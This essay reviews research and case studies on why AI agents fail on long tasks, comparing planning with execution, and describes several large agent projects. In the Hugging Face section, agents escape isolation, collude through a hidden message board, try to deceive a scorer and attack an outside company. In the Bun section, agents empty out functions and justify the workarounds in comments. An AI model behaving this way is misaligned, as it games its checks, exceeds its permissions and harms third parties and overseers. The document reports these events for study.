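In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran experiments to find out why AI agents fail more often as tasks get longer. They gave an agent a complete plan and watched whether it followed it, replaced its planner with a stronger one while keeping the same workers, or rewrote its record of what it had already done. If agents fail mostly by making mistakes while carrying out sound plans, then reducing those mistakes would let them finish much longer projects with the planning ability they already have. If they fail mostly because they plan badly, then better workers wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still be following bad plans.

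### When the plan comes with the task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the planning from a task. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the words determined each step and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge needed, the model could fail only at execution.

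The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right. So a model that can do every step of a plan may still be unlikely to finish it.

A short calculation explains how this happens. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of H correct steps in a row is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting p^H equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

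H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

With 95% accuracy per step, H is −0.693 ÷ −0.0513, or about 13.5 steps. With 99.5% accuracy, it is −0.693 ÷ −0.00501, or about 138 steps. An improvement of 4.5 percentage points therefore makes H about ten times larger. The same improvement would look modest on a test of short questions, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

The formula also works for other success rates, with the chosen rate in place of 0.5. The model that completes 138 steps half the time can complete only two if it has to succeed 99% of the time. This matters for any part of a campaign where a mistake can't be undone.

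Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did far better. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the largest number of words it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not handle even two words. DeepSeek R1, a related model trained to reason first, handled about 200, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled more than 1,000. By the formula, 80% accuracy over 1,000 steps means roughly one uncorrected error in every 4,500 steps. Newer models have overtaken all of these.

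Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped only a little. The improvement came from working through the steps in order, so a developer who wants reliable execution should let each burst reason for longer before adding bursts that repeat the same work. However, the attempts didn't share notes, so this isn't a comparison between a continuous planner and a relay of bursts that pass notes along.

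### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task, but in the running-total test it fell as the turns went by. This may have been because the context window held more text, or because the models could see their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented one, controlled its share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn.

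When the invented history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on that turn, so the length of the text did not hurt their accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, the models made more mistakes, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. The effect probably occurs because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so a page of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task as they go.

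A fresh burst might help because it would not see the earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tried something similar by deleting old turns from the context window, and accuracy improved considerably. They point out that this works only because each step needs just the latest total from the past. The total is therefore a sufficient summary of the earlier steps, but a campaign can rarely be summarized so completely.

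Deleting the history stops old errors from encouraging new ones, but it doesn't correct an error already in the total. If one burst hands over a total that is 30 too high, every later burst can add perfectly and the final answer will still be 30 too high. Similarly, an agent that inherits an inflated cash figure for the scheduling company can reason correctly from it and still bankrupt the company, so somebody has to check the notes against the bank statement.

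Reasoning before each answer removed the effect as well. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may make models less likely to continue earlier patterns in the text. They also point out that the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thought about each turn anew, much like a fresh burst. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more. Either way, this argument for frequent fresh starts is weaker for today's agents, most of which reason before they act. The experiment used an addition task, so it can't show whether agents persist with a bad strategy because they can see how long they have followed it.

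### Why the best-looking next step can be a trap

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents fail at planning. In their view, an agent that always takes the step that looks best now will fail on long tasks, even if it judges each step sensibly and carries it out perfectly.

In the smallest example, the agent makes one decision, between a and b, and a looks better. Neither option gives an immediate reward. On the next step, b gives a reward of M and a still gives nothing, so an agent that picks the better-looking option ends with nothing. At the scheduling company, a might be a sales drive that fills the calendar with meetings, and b might be a month of repairs that customers won't notice until the software stops crashing.

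The theorem extends this example to any agent whose scoring prefers one action to another. For any task of two or more steps and any M, however large, there is an environment in which the agent earns nothing while the best plan earns at least M. The proof uses the same example with M set as high as you like. Keeping several candidate plans doesn't solve the problem if the agent still ranks them by how good they look early on. Beam search, for example, keeps only the best-looking beginnings. If it keeps eight, nine attractive dead ends are enough to displace the good plan before its payoff becomes visible.

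Looking one step beyond the choice solves the small example, because the agent then sees M. But an agent with any fixed limit on foresight can still fail on some tasks. Suppose an agent counts only the next k rewards, and every payoff comes one step later than that. Wang and colleagues prove that over H steps it can miss (H − 1) ÷ (k + 1) payoffs, rounded down. In a 100-step task, an agent that counts three rewards ahead can miss 24 payoffs, and one that counts nine ahead can miss nine.

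These are worst cases, in which the score may contain no reliable information about the future. If the score accurately estimated the long-run value of each step, picking the highest score would be the right policy. Repairs may look better to an experienced chief executive because she has already thought about next year. How far the theorem applies to a language model therefore depends on what goes into the model's judgement, which only experiments can show.

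Wang and colleagues ran theirs mainly on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts, usually only a few links per question. They gave the agent a part of the database that was certain to contain a correct route, so it could not fail for lack of information. They compared four ways of choosing the next link. The most elaborate, which they call FLARE, works as follows:

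1. From the present position, the agent imagines several sequences of up to three steps.
2. A language model compares the sequences as wholes and scores them.
3. FLARE credits each score to the earlier steps in the sequence, including the first.
4. The agent takes only the first step with the best average, then plans again from its new position.

In the table, accuracy is for the ComplexWebQuestions test, averaged over four models and two scaffolds. The other two columns combine several tests. A trap is an option the researchers chose because it looked best at first but led to a poor result.

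| Way of choosing | Accuracy | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The first decision accounted for most of the difference. The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced every agent to begin with a correct step, and every agent failed when forced into the trap. Looking ahead also partly compensated for using a weaker model. In one scaffold, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 73.9% with FLARE, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 68.6% by choosing one step at a time. In the other scaffold, both scored about 58%.

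In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, FLARE also raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. This result suggests that a model can learn much of the necessary foresight in training and use it while reasoning, although Wang and colleagues treat reasoning and planning as different in kind.

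None of this is evidence against short bursts themselves. As published, FLARE already works in very short bursts: it starts each decision with an empty record of imagined futures, looks several steps ahead, chooses one action and stops. In ALFWorld, an agent that searched ahead but then committed to a whole sequence of actions succeeded 73.5% of the time, about four percentage points less than FLARE. The theorem applies to short-sighted planners, regardless of how long they run. FLARE can discard its earlier planning in the database tests because the current state contains everything it needs, whereas a new planner at the scheduling company would depend on the notes for that information.

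### Do models hold a plan they haven't written down?

A continuous AI planner would have an advantage over a relay if it carried a long-range plan in its internal activity without putting it into words. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans within a single chain of reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. At each point in the chain, they used a probe, a tool for reading information out of a model's internal activity, to try to predict the final answer, the words to come and the total length of the reasoning.

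In problems that needed several dependent steps, the probe could read the answer reliably only near the end, after the model had done the relevant calculation. Earlier in the chain, the probe sometimes found a rough hint of the answer, but it was less accurate than the answer the model would have given if asked immediately. Predictions of later words got worse with distance, and predictions of the total length were unreliable. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan precisely only a short way ahead.

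If so, a model makes most of its plan as it writes, and the saved text that a new burst reloads would leave out little of the plan. These models may have no close equivalent to Newman's unwritten understanding of Scalyr. The evidence is limited because the problems were short and a probe can miss information stored in a form it can't decode.

The finding is a reason to make agents write out the consequences of each option before they choose, as FLARE does in effect. It also agrees with FLARE's results about first steps, because a few positions in the chain mattered much more than the rest. For Qwen3-32B, Xu and colleagues told right answers from wrong ones better by looking at a few critical words than by averaging the model's confidence over the whole chain. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

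### Where a stronger model helps most

Another way to find the weak point is to strengthen one part of a system at a time. In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built three agents that worked together to do errands on real websites, such as finding a surge protector on Amazon that met certain conditions. The planner wrote a plan, updated it after each action and named the next sub-goal. The actor clicked and typed. The memory manager supplied summaries of similar errands that had gone well.

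The researchers gave one agent at a time a larger model, from Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept the other two the same. They then fitted a line to the results:

success rate = α × log(model size) + β

A larger α means that success rises faster as the model grows. It was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor, 5.6 for the memory manager, and 15.6 when all three grew together. Upgrading the planner therefore helped most, and doing so alone brought most of the benefit of upgrading all three. But the actor's α was three-quarters of the planner's, so failures of execution could still matter considerably. The figures are rough, because each line was fitted to only a handful of model sizes and the line for the whole team fitted loosely.

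The memory manager retrieved lessons from other errands, so its low figure doesn't show that notes on the current errand hardly matter. Those notes were in the plan itself. At each step, the planner wrote a new plan using its earlier plan and the recent screenshots and actions. The experiment suggests that a capable model should read and rewrite the plan, which is different from requiring a model that has worked on the errand since the start.

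Wu and colleagues also compared teams with single agents built from the same models. The table gives the share of errands completed on four websites.

| Model | One agent | Planner and actor | Planner, actor and memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3% | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 44.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 40.7% | 43.6% |

The full team beat the single agent by 32 points with the weakest model but by less than 8 with the strongest. Separating planning from action may mostly help models that otherwise lose track of the goal, in which case the advantage would shrink further with today's models. The single agents also chose each action by considering the current page, without a separate written plan, so some of the team's gain may have come from keeping a plan, which a single agent could also do. Extra memory could also lower performance, as on a test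 of using software tools, where a Qwen3-VL-8B team scored 8.71 for task completion without the memory manager and 8.10 with it.

In training experiments, planning was again the main weakness overall, but not on every site. Training only the planner raised the Qwen2.5-VL-7B team's average from 27.4% to 35.1% over a wider set of web tasks. On Amazon, a team with a trained planner succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a team with a trained actor. On Google Maps, the two teams tied at 58.5%. On Coursera, training both together did best, with 42.9% against 38.1% for training the planner alone.

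### One full history or a separate one for each part

Most agents keep a single growing history of everything they have done. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, argue that this makes it harder for an agent to concentrate on the current part of a task and lets an error in one part affect the others. In their alternative, Task-Decoupled Planning, a supervisor first divides the task into subtasks and records which depend on which. A planner and an executor then handle each subtask, seeing only its description, the results of the subtasks it depends on and their own work on it so far. After each batch of subtasks, the supervisor can revise the remaining ones.

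In one example, an agent plans a trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois. It finds no return flight from Peoria on the right day, so it looks for another way home while the hotel search continues. Keeping the hotel search going saves work if there is a good train. But if there is no reasonable way home from Peoria, the hotels there are useless and the agent should choose another city. The supervisor would then have to notice that the transport problem affects the whole plan.

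The researchers compared Task-Decoupled Planning with ReAct, a standard agent that alternates reasoning and action and keeps its whole history. On 100 questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, Task-Decoupled Planning scored 73% and ReAct scored 72% with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o, Task-Decoupled Planning scored 69% and ReAct scored 73%. On 100 simulated science experiments, Task-Decoupled Planning scored 56.2 points out of 100 and ReAct scored 58.3 with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o, Task-Decoupled Planning scored 53.2 and ReAct scored 50.6. In samples this small, these differences could be due to chance.

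The largest gap came in travel planning. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Task-Decoupled Planning met 32.5% of the firm requirements, such as staying within the budget, whereas ReAct met 15%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 20% and 15%. But Task-Decoupled Planning produced a fully acceptable itinerary for only one of 120 trips with DeepSeek-V3.2 and for none with GPT-4o. A budget connects all the parts of a trip, since an expensive flight leaves less for hotels, and an agent that sees only the hotels can't make that trade-off. Wentworth expects this difficulty when people divide a problem without seeing the whole. Having the full history was not enough either, since ReAct had it and produced no acceptable itinerary with either model.

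Task-Decoupled Planning, with its separate histories, wrote about 82% less text on the Wikipedia questions and 70 to 75% less on the science experiments than Plan-and-Act, a method that revises one overall plan whenever something goes wrong. Savings like these could help offset the extra work of a relay's handoffs. But Li and colleagues did not test their system with the full history restored and everything else unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the separate histories and how much from dividing the task well.

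This is limited evidence about top-level planning, because the supervisor stayed responsible for the whole task and only the planning of individual subtasks was done with a restricted view. Both this system and the website team still needed some component to look after the overall goal, but neither experiment shows that this component had to remember everything.

Whether a full history helps depends on what it contains and what would replace it. Models that answered without reasoning did worse when the history was full of their own mistakes. A full history helped Lidayan's agents, whose own notes were unreliable, but gave Chittepu's agents little advantage over a well-designed summary.

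### Which failures grow with length

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, by a different team (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), classifies agents' failures without restricting how they could fail. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, however many actions an agent takes. An agent that repeats the same mistake 50 times therefore doesn't count as having attempted a long task.

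They lengthened operating system and database tasks by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks, and website and robot tasks by joining several independent tasks together. Joining tasks tests whether an agent can keep track of several jobs at once, but it doesn't produce a long task in METR's sense, because different agents could do the jobs separately.

As tasks got longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate. In a typical planning failure, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. A typical memory failure was forgetting a restriction given at the start. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models won't be enough without better methods for planning, memory and control during execution.

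This doesn't contradict the running-total experiment. Sinha's models had no opportunity to plan badly, so their failures show that execution can fail on its own, but not how often it does when an agent must also plan. The agents on websites and databases could fail in both ways. A language model did most of the sorting of failures by cause, and on a sample of 40 runs it agreed well with human experts (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experts agreed less with each other (0.61), so the reason for a failure was often debatable.

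One failed run could also belong to several categories. An agent might plan badly because it forgot a restriction, and for such cases Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit list of restrictions rather than training the agent on more examples of planning. Some apparent planning failures are therefore failures of note-keeping. A relay that rereads an unaltered list at every handoff might avoid them more often than an agent in one long session that last saw the restriction hours ago.

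Planning in these categories mostly means choosing and ordering the steps of a subtask. For example, deleting the backup too early is a serious error, but it isn't an error in top-level planning.

### Short tasks with fixed aims

All these experiments are very small compared with a campaign. The website errands took about 90 to 320 seconds on average and stopped after 15 steps. The agents in the comparison of histories had at most 60 steps. GPT-5's thousand additions took many steps but involved no decisions. Several of the results also come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now far behind the best, and on the websites a separate planner helped the strongest model least.

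The goal rarely changed either. If there is no flight from Peoria, an agent has to look for another route, but the traveller still wants to visit Illinois. No agent had to decide whether its task was still worth doing, or work out from twenty weak signs, spread over several months, that it had chosen the wrong one. Feedback usually came within minutes, so the tests could not measure how well a planner copes when evidence against its strategy arrives late.

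It is therefore hard to say how the balance between planning and execution would change over two years. The growing share of planning failures suggests that planning would matter more, as does the fact that an agent could waste months pursuing the wrong aim. But a long campaign also gives an agent more chances to notice and replace a bad plan, which a 15-step limit hardly allows. None of the teams compared a planner that remembered a whole project with an equally capable one that took over using notes, when both had to decide whether to change course.

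## Who held the plan in long projects run by AI agents?

In 2026, AI agents spent days or weeks building a compiler and a web browser, translating a large program into another programming language, and working on software and research projects for an AI safety researcher. In July, hundreds of agents attacked another company's servers without being asked to. None of these was a controlled experiment, but all were far larger than the errands and puzzles researchers use as tests. The questions for each are who set the aim, who divided the work, where the plan was stored, and who changed it when something went wrong.

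### A compiler built without a planner

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic got 16 agents to write a compiler for the C language from scratch. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and the result could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

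The agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with an empty context window. Even if all 16 agents had worked round the clock, the average session would have lasted less than three hours, much shorter than the week or two in Cotra's scheme. In each new session, the agent spent a good deal of time working out where the project stood. To speed this up, Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of the approaches that had failed.

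No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the file, and a new session began. Carlini left each agent to decide what to do next, and most picked the most obvious problem.

Carlini did much of the top-level planning for this project himself, though it looks as if there was none. He chose the aim, specified parts of the design, and gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the program's structure. He put most of his effort into the tests, because he expected agents with a flawed test to solve the wrong problem.

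A test suite is a large set of checks, each of which runs the program on some input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose a new compiler fails 300 of 1,000 checks. The failures form a list of separate tasks, because an agent can usually fix one without knowing about the others. The number of failures measures progress, a new failure shows that the last change broke something, and an empty list means the work is finished. An agent that remembers nothing can therefore find something useful to do by running the tests. However, the tests don't show whether anyone needs the compiler or which important features lack tests.

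The tests no longer divided the work once the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got round this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then worked, the fault was not in the files given to the agents' compiler. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. Because each agent had different files, each could work on a different bug.

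Halving the set of possible files at each attempt finds one faulty file among 1,024 in ten attempts. But some files failed only in combination with another, and 1,024 files make more than half a million pairs, so finding those took another search method. The reference compiler had turned one indivisible job into many separate ones, and Wentworth expects that kind of division to be the hardest part of planning. But a person saw that the job needed dividing and worked out how to do it. He also had more experience of the project than an agent had in any session, since he had set the same task for earlier Claude models.

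Carlini also stepped in near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, and added stricter automatic checks on every change. The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and two of its supporting tools were unreliable. The programs it compiled were less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations switched off, even though an agent had been assigned to the problem. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

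The account is Anthropic's own, but the code is public, and Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed it. According to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write. He thought design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing code. A textbook compiler is weak evidence about strategy because textbooks already contain most of the large decisions.

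### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, also began with agents that had no leader, but this didn't work for Cursor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by its engineer Wilson Lin, describes running hundreds of agents at once on projects that usually take human teams months. According to ZenML's summary, the leaderless agents held each other up by locking shared resources and tended to avoid risk. Cursor replaced this arrangement with planners and workers. The agents then built a web browser in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code.

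Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that a single agent had already failed at the browser because the job overwhelmed it. In the later design, a root planner delegated parts of the job to subplanners, which delegated to workers, and the number of agents grew into the thousands. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison's (2026) short commentary on Lin's post, adds that a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. So agents made some decisions, such as when to stop, that Greenblatt had to make for his agents.

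It isn't clear why Carlini's agents could work without planners when Cursor's could not. Sixteen agents may be able to share one folder of claims where hundreds would get in each other's way. Another possible reason is that Carlini's tests supplied a steady stream of small tasks, whereas Cursor's planners had to create theirs. If the second reason matters more, a project needs planners when no test suite can supply its tasks, as is usually the case in a company rescue.

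People at Cursor still chose the aim, and they changed how the agents were organised when the setup failed. The hierarchy, like other splits between planner and workers, leaves open how much the planner needs to remember.

Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor's researchers found the agents could mostly keep going for days without drifting from the task, but Cursor was judging a product it sells. The agents wrote a million lines of code, but a browser can be very large without working well.

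### Translating Bun

Jarred Sumner's project to rewrite Bun had a detailed plan before the agents wrote any code. Bun, which Sumner created and Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. It was written in the Zig programming language and kept crashing or leaking memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that caused these problems. Up to 64 agents at a time, running mostly on an early version of Claude Fable 5, finished in 11 days in May at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

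Sumner asked two "big questions" at the start and called everything else tactics. He decided to translate the whole program at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the new code close enough to the old that his team could still maintain it. Before that, he had made a larger decision, to leave Zig. He had planned to stay with it and adopt stricter coding rules, because a year without new features was out of the question. He gave the new model a week's trial without expecting it to work, and abandoned that plan when its code was passing a large share of the tests a few days later.

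Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Agents then produced a second file that listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Other agents checked both files, and Sumner read them too. He tried the method on three files before running the agents on all 1,448.

After that, about 50 workflows directed the agents. Each workflow looped through a list of items, assigning one agent to deal with each item and others to review the result. The items were first files to translate, then compiler errors (about 16,000 at one stage), and finally failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

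The old program left the planner even less to do than Carlini's tests had. Bun came with some 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks, and these worked whichever language Bun was written in. The old code also determined what nearly every part of the new code should do. An agent translating the nine-hundredth file didn't have to understand why Bun worked as it did. It only had to check that its translation did the same thing. A chief executive can't check her decisions against an earlier, successful version of the same rescue.

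One part of the job did require a view of the whole program. Sumner wanted to split the new code into about 100 parts that could be compiled separately, which is impossible if two parts depend on each other. He had tried to untangle these dependencies in advance but hadn't gone far enough. So he had one workflow decide where the tangled code should go and write the decisions down, and another carry them out. This is better evidence for Cotra's view than the translation of single files, since agents worked out how to divide the whole program and passed the plan on in writing. But the compiler would reject a bad division, so mistakes were much easier to find than they are in strategy.

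Sumner changed the process when it failed. Two minutes into the first full run, agents began hiding and erasing each other's unfinished work with commands meant for a single programmer, so he had Claude ban those commands in the workflow. Later, agents took an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace troublesome functions with empty ones, and they wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours. He watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, so he was the project's continuous planner and no agent had to be.

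The reviewing agents were useful partly because each saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it. Each was also told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner thinks an agent that has just written code is biased towards getting it accepted, as a human programmer would be. The reviewers caught serious errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. A planner who has followed a campaign from the start might benefit in the same way from showing her plan to someone who hasn't heard the arguments for it.

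But the reviewers and the tests missed some faults. The new version had 19 known regressions, or faults that the old one lacked, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line meant to check the result of a step also carried out the step. The customer version left out such checks to save time, so the step never happened there, although the developer version worked. The agents that wrote the code and those that reviewed it were copies of one model, so they may have overlooked the same problems.

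Sumner works for Anthropic and was describing an Anthropic product, so his account of the process is self-reported too. Outsiders can at least confirm that the result is in use. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was running on the new version of Bun.

### Greenblatt's orchestrator

Ryan Greenblatt's software trials for Redwood Research were easy to check, but research projects rarely have a reference program or a complete set of tests. He also wrote an orchestrator, software that manages a group of agents, to automate small AI safety research projects. On fairly straightforward projects, the agents completed pieces of work that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks.

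At first, the main problem was that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. Greenblatt mostly fixed this with better instructions and changes to the orchestrator, and poor judgement then became the main problem. The agents made questionable choices or decided that something was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them carry out a project far more thoroughly than it deserved, so that the useful work got done along with a lot of low-value work. Extra work can make up for weak strategy in this way only while it does no harm and the project has the resources for it. On the hard AI research task, the agents were already wasting much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

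Greenblatt expects that a person could improve the large software projects considerably by giving the agents 15 minutes of advice for each day they run. He says many of the agents' mistakes are obvious even to someone who knows little about the project's current state, and some happen because the agents lose sight of the bigger picture. Such an adviser would be much like Bob, the newcomer in the tag-team test, and could do little to help if the agents mainly lacked accumulated knowledge of the project. This suggests that they mainly lacked judgement, which would hold back a continuous AI planner as much as a relay.

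This evidence has limits. Greenblatt gave his impression of the advice's effect without measuring it, and he adds that the agents aren't very good at using the advice. A newcomer may also see only the obvious mistakes and miss those that take months of experience to recognise. All of the evidence is self-reported, and nobody else can repeat the trials because Redwood Research has not identified the two large software projects. Greenblatt did run the trials several times with different instructions and settings, and the results changed surprisingly little.

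### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

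The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra, the main advocate of short bursts, work at METR, and Greenblatt took part on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the messages and about 1,300 agents' own records, including their reasoning. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to one internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names an internal research model as the main cause.

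OpenAI had told each agent to complete its exercise by one particular method, but this was impossible for roughly a third of the exercises. Agents with impossible exercises aimed instead to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and agents that arrived later took up the same aim. Agents realised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their assignment, but they expected to learn something there about the scorer that would help the whole group. The agents had replaced the aim that people set for them, and no person had approved the change.

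The nearest thing to a top-level planner was an agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name). It arrived about ten hours after another agent had started the message board. Both had the same exercise, but the newcomer had far more of its budget left. It asked for the first agent's full notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer saw from the notes that the first agent had already done one inspection, so it skipped that and began assigning work to hundreds of other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that while it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

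This was a handoff from one planner to another, and the second planner did more than the first. It differed from a pure relay because the first agent was still running and could answer questions. The agents' shared training probably also helped. They often understood very short, cryptic messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. A human successor would presumably have needed much longer notes.

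In the handoff, the first agent also passed on a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how each agent had found its answer as well as whether the answer was right. The agents had inferred this from the published paper on ExploitGym. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours. The projects that PHASEONE[big] organised to deceive the scorer, and the attack that grew out of them, were therefore unnecessary even for the agents' own aim.

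The mistake was hard to discover because an agent stopped running after it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked failing their own exercises in order to send back information about the scorer. But the notes recorded a guess as an established fact, which Ought's experiments suggested a relay should guard against. A single planner with a perfect memory could have read the same paper and made the same mistake, and it would also have had no predecessor to pass on a doubt.

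Wijk and colleagues identify several central coordinators of the attack, none of which made all the main decisions. The agent that had started the board asked whether anybody had access to Hugging Face, and another obtained access the next day. On 11 July a third set up a place on the board to organise the work, and hundreds of agents switched to it within hours. Two more then did much of the work of assigning parts of the attack. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments but was "not a primary coordinator of the attack". It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the exercises and apparently lost interest when other agents found no such connection.

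The agents also invented rules for handing over responsibility. They marked shared files with an owner and used the words "hold" and "veto" to stop each other from acting. In one case, a file's owner stopped responding when the file disappeared. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar delay, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner accepted the change when it came back. Another time, an agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. A written rule could keep the work moving when an agent stopped responding, but it didn't guarantee that anyone had considered the decision.

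It is hard to tell how far the message board could replace a coordinator's own memory. The messages survived when a technical fault returned an agent to an earlier state, so in that respect the board was more reliable than the agents. But early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and activity on the attack fell sharply. Those that stopped included the last of the eleven agents that an AI analysis had picked out as the most important coordinators. The drop might mean the remaining agents couldn't carry on from the messages alone, but there were also far fewer of them, the attack had turned up nothing useful about the scorer, and Hugging Face shut them out the next day.

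The agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer by the end of the period the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some goals that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone, because individuals were willing to sacrifice their own results. They can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The episode shows that a large group of agents can pursue a shared aim and change direction without a single director, though it lasted less than a week, which is short for a campaign. Several of the agents that directed parts of it ran for days at a time, so it doesn't show that each coordinator could have worked in short bursts.

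Only this one of the five cases had an outside investigation, and it was not fully independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the records and could remove confidential details, while METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents made errors, and the investigators warn that the agents' summaries may have made the attackers look better coordinated than they were.

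| Project | Who set the aim | Who divided the work | Where the plan was stored | Who changed it when something went wrong | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | An Anthropic researcher | Agents chose their own tasks, which the researcher's tests had separated | Tests, task files and progress notes | The researcher changed the tests, and agents fixed bugs | The researcher himself |
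| Cursor's browser | Cursor | Planner and subplanner agents | Tasks written by the planners | Cursor's engineers changed the organisation | Cursor |
| Bun in Rust | Bun's creator | His workflows, with agents dividing the tangled code | Porting guide, workflows, old code and tests | Bun's creator, who had Claude edit the workflows | Bun's creator |
| Greenblatt's projects | Greenblatt | Agents, following his guidance | Written guidance and the agents' own tests | Greenblatt gave reminders, and agents corrected errors by testing | Greenblatt |
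| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI at first, then the agents | Several coordinating agents | Shared messages and files, and the coordinators' own memory | Agents, as they made discoveries | Outside investigators, using records from OpenAI |

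## What does a time-horizon score say about strategic ability?

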